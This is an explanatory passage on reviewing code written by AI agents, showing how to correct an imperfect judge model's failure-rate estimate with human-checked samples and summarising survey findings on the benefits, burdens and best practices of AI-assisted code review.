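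Giving the judge information the author lacked may help more than adding another judge. A reviewer model that reads the payment service's incident reports could catch the retry, even if the same model wrote the code.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

A firm can use an imperfect judge to estimate its failure rate if people check a sample of the verdicts. Suppose the agent produces 2,000 changes in a few weeks and the judge rejects 100 of them, or 5%. Engineers who know the code then read 50 of the rejected changes and 150 of the accepted ones, picked at random from each group:

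| Judge's verdict | Share of all changes | Engineers checked | Engineers found faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 5% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Accept | 95% | 150 | 9 | 6% |

The corrected failure rate weights each group by its size, just as weighting corrected the thumbs-up ratings of satisfied and dissatisfied users:

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.087

The true rate of faulty changes is therefore about 8.7%, even though the judge rejected only 5% of changes. Four in ten of its rejections were false alarms, and it accepted roughly two-thirds of all the faulty changes.

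The check takes 200 × 0.4 = 80 hours, half of the team's weekly capacity, and gives a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points. Reading 200 random changes without a judge would have given about 3.9 points, so this judge saves almost no work. If a better judge rejected 9% of changes and was right about 80% of those, and only 1% of the changes it accepted were faulty, the margin would shrink to about 1.8 points. Matching that without a judge would take more than four times as many human labels.

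As with human reviewers, high raw agreement means little when most changes are sound. A judge that accepted every change here would agree with the engineers 91% of the time.

The correction applies only to the overall rate, so it doesn't identify which accepted changes are faulty. If the agent starts to make a new kind of mistake, or the firm replaces the judge's model, the old shares of 60% and 6% may no longer hold, and engineers have to check a new sample. The corrected rate also leaves out any kinds of fault the engineers overlook, because the calculation treats their verdicts as correct.

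### AI review in practice

Most people who use AI for code review think it helps. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse. AI made 68% feel faster and 11% feel slower.

More than half of respondents (56%) said keeping up with the number of pull requests had become harder since AI began writing code, while 22% said it had become easier. Neither using AI for review nor seeing AI comments on the changes they reviewed was linked to less difficulty, regardless of how often they did either. Respondents who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not.

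AI review probably did not cause that extra difficulty. One interviewee wrote his own review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews, so overload may lead people to adopt AI. The survey cannot separate this effect from any difficulty caused by AI review, and it had few non-users for comparison, since 82% of respondents had used AI for review themselves. AI may also speed up each review while the number of reviews grows enough to outweigh the time saved.

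AI comments create extra work. Respondents who answered these questions reported four problems that occurred at least half the time: 54% said that the comments missed important issues, 42% that they dwelt on trivia, 35% that they were inaccurate and 28% that they were difficult or slow to verify. One interviewee described authors changing working code because of AI comments that seemed sensible but were not.

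Nearly half of reviewers (46%) used AI to generate comments and then chose which ones to post, while 23% let it post comments automatically. Only 13% used it to decide which pull requests to read first, so most were not using AI for the kind of selection RADAR does.

### What reviewers find most helpful

Newman and colleagues also asked which other changes to the review process people had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The last column is the third column divided by the second, so it is approximate.

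| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Share of users who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain their intentions and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge of the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Changes must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% | 37% |
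| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% | 14% |

Self-review ranks first partly because many people have tried it. Relative to the number of users, explaining intentions does slightly better and training does best. But the last column is also biased, because anyone who had used only two strategies could name both. The figures support the rough conclusion that reviewers prefer work done by authors before review to meetings about culture, but they don't support much finer distinctions.

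As part of self-review, authors can run an AI review and respond to it before asking a colleague to look. Newman and colleagues recommend this because it gives the author, who should know the change best, the work of sorting good AI comments from bad ones. One engineering manager asks everyone to run the team's review agent before they open a pull request, then runs the same check himself to see whether they did. Newman and colleagues caution that authors and reviewers see different things, so an author's own AI review may not free reviewers to think about design.

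These ratings record which strategies people liked but, as Newman and colleagues point out, do not show how many faults or hours any strategy saved. Even a small time saving could matter. If self-review cut each review from 24 minutes to 20 at 394 pull requests a week, the invented team's utilisation would fall to 0.82 and the average time to finish a review would drop from 25 hours to about two.

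A firm could test this by requiring self-review from a random half of its teams for a few months. It would need to count the extra time authors spend as well as the time reviewers save. It would also need to plant the same faults in both groups' changes after self-review, because reviews could get shorter if reviewers trust the authors' checks and look less closely.
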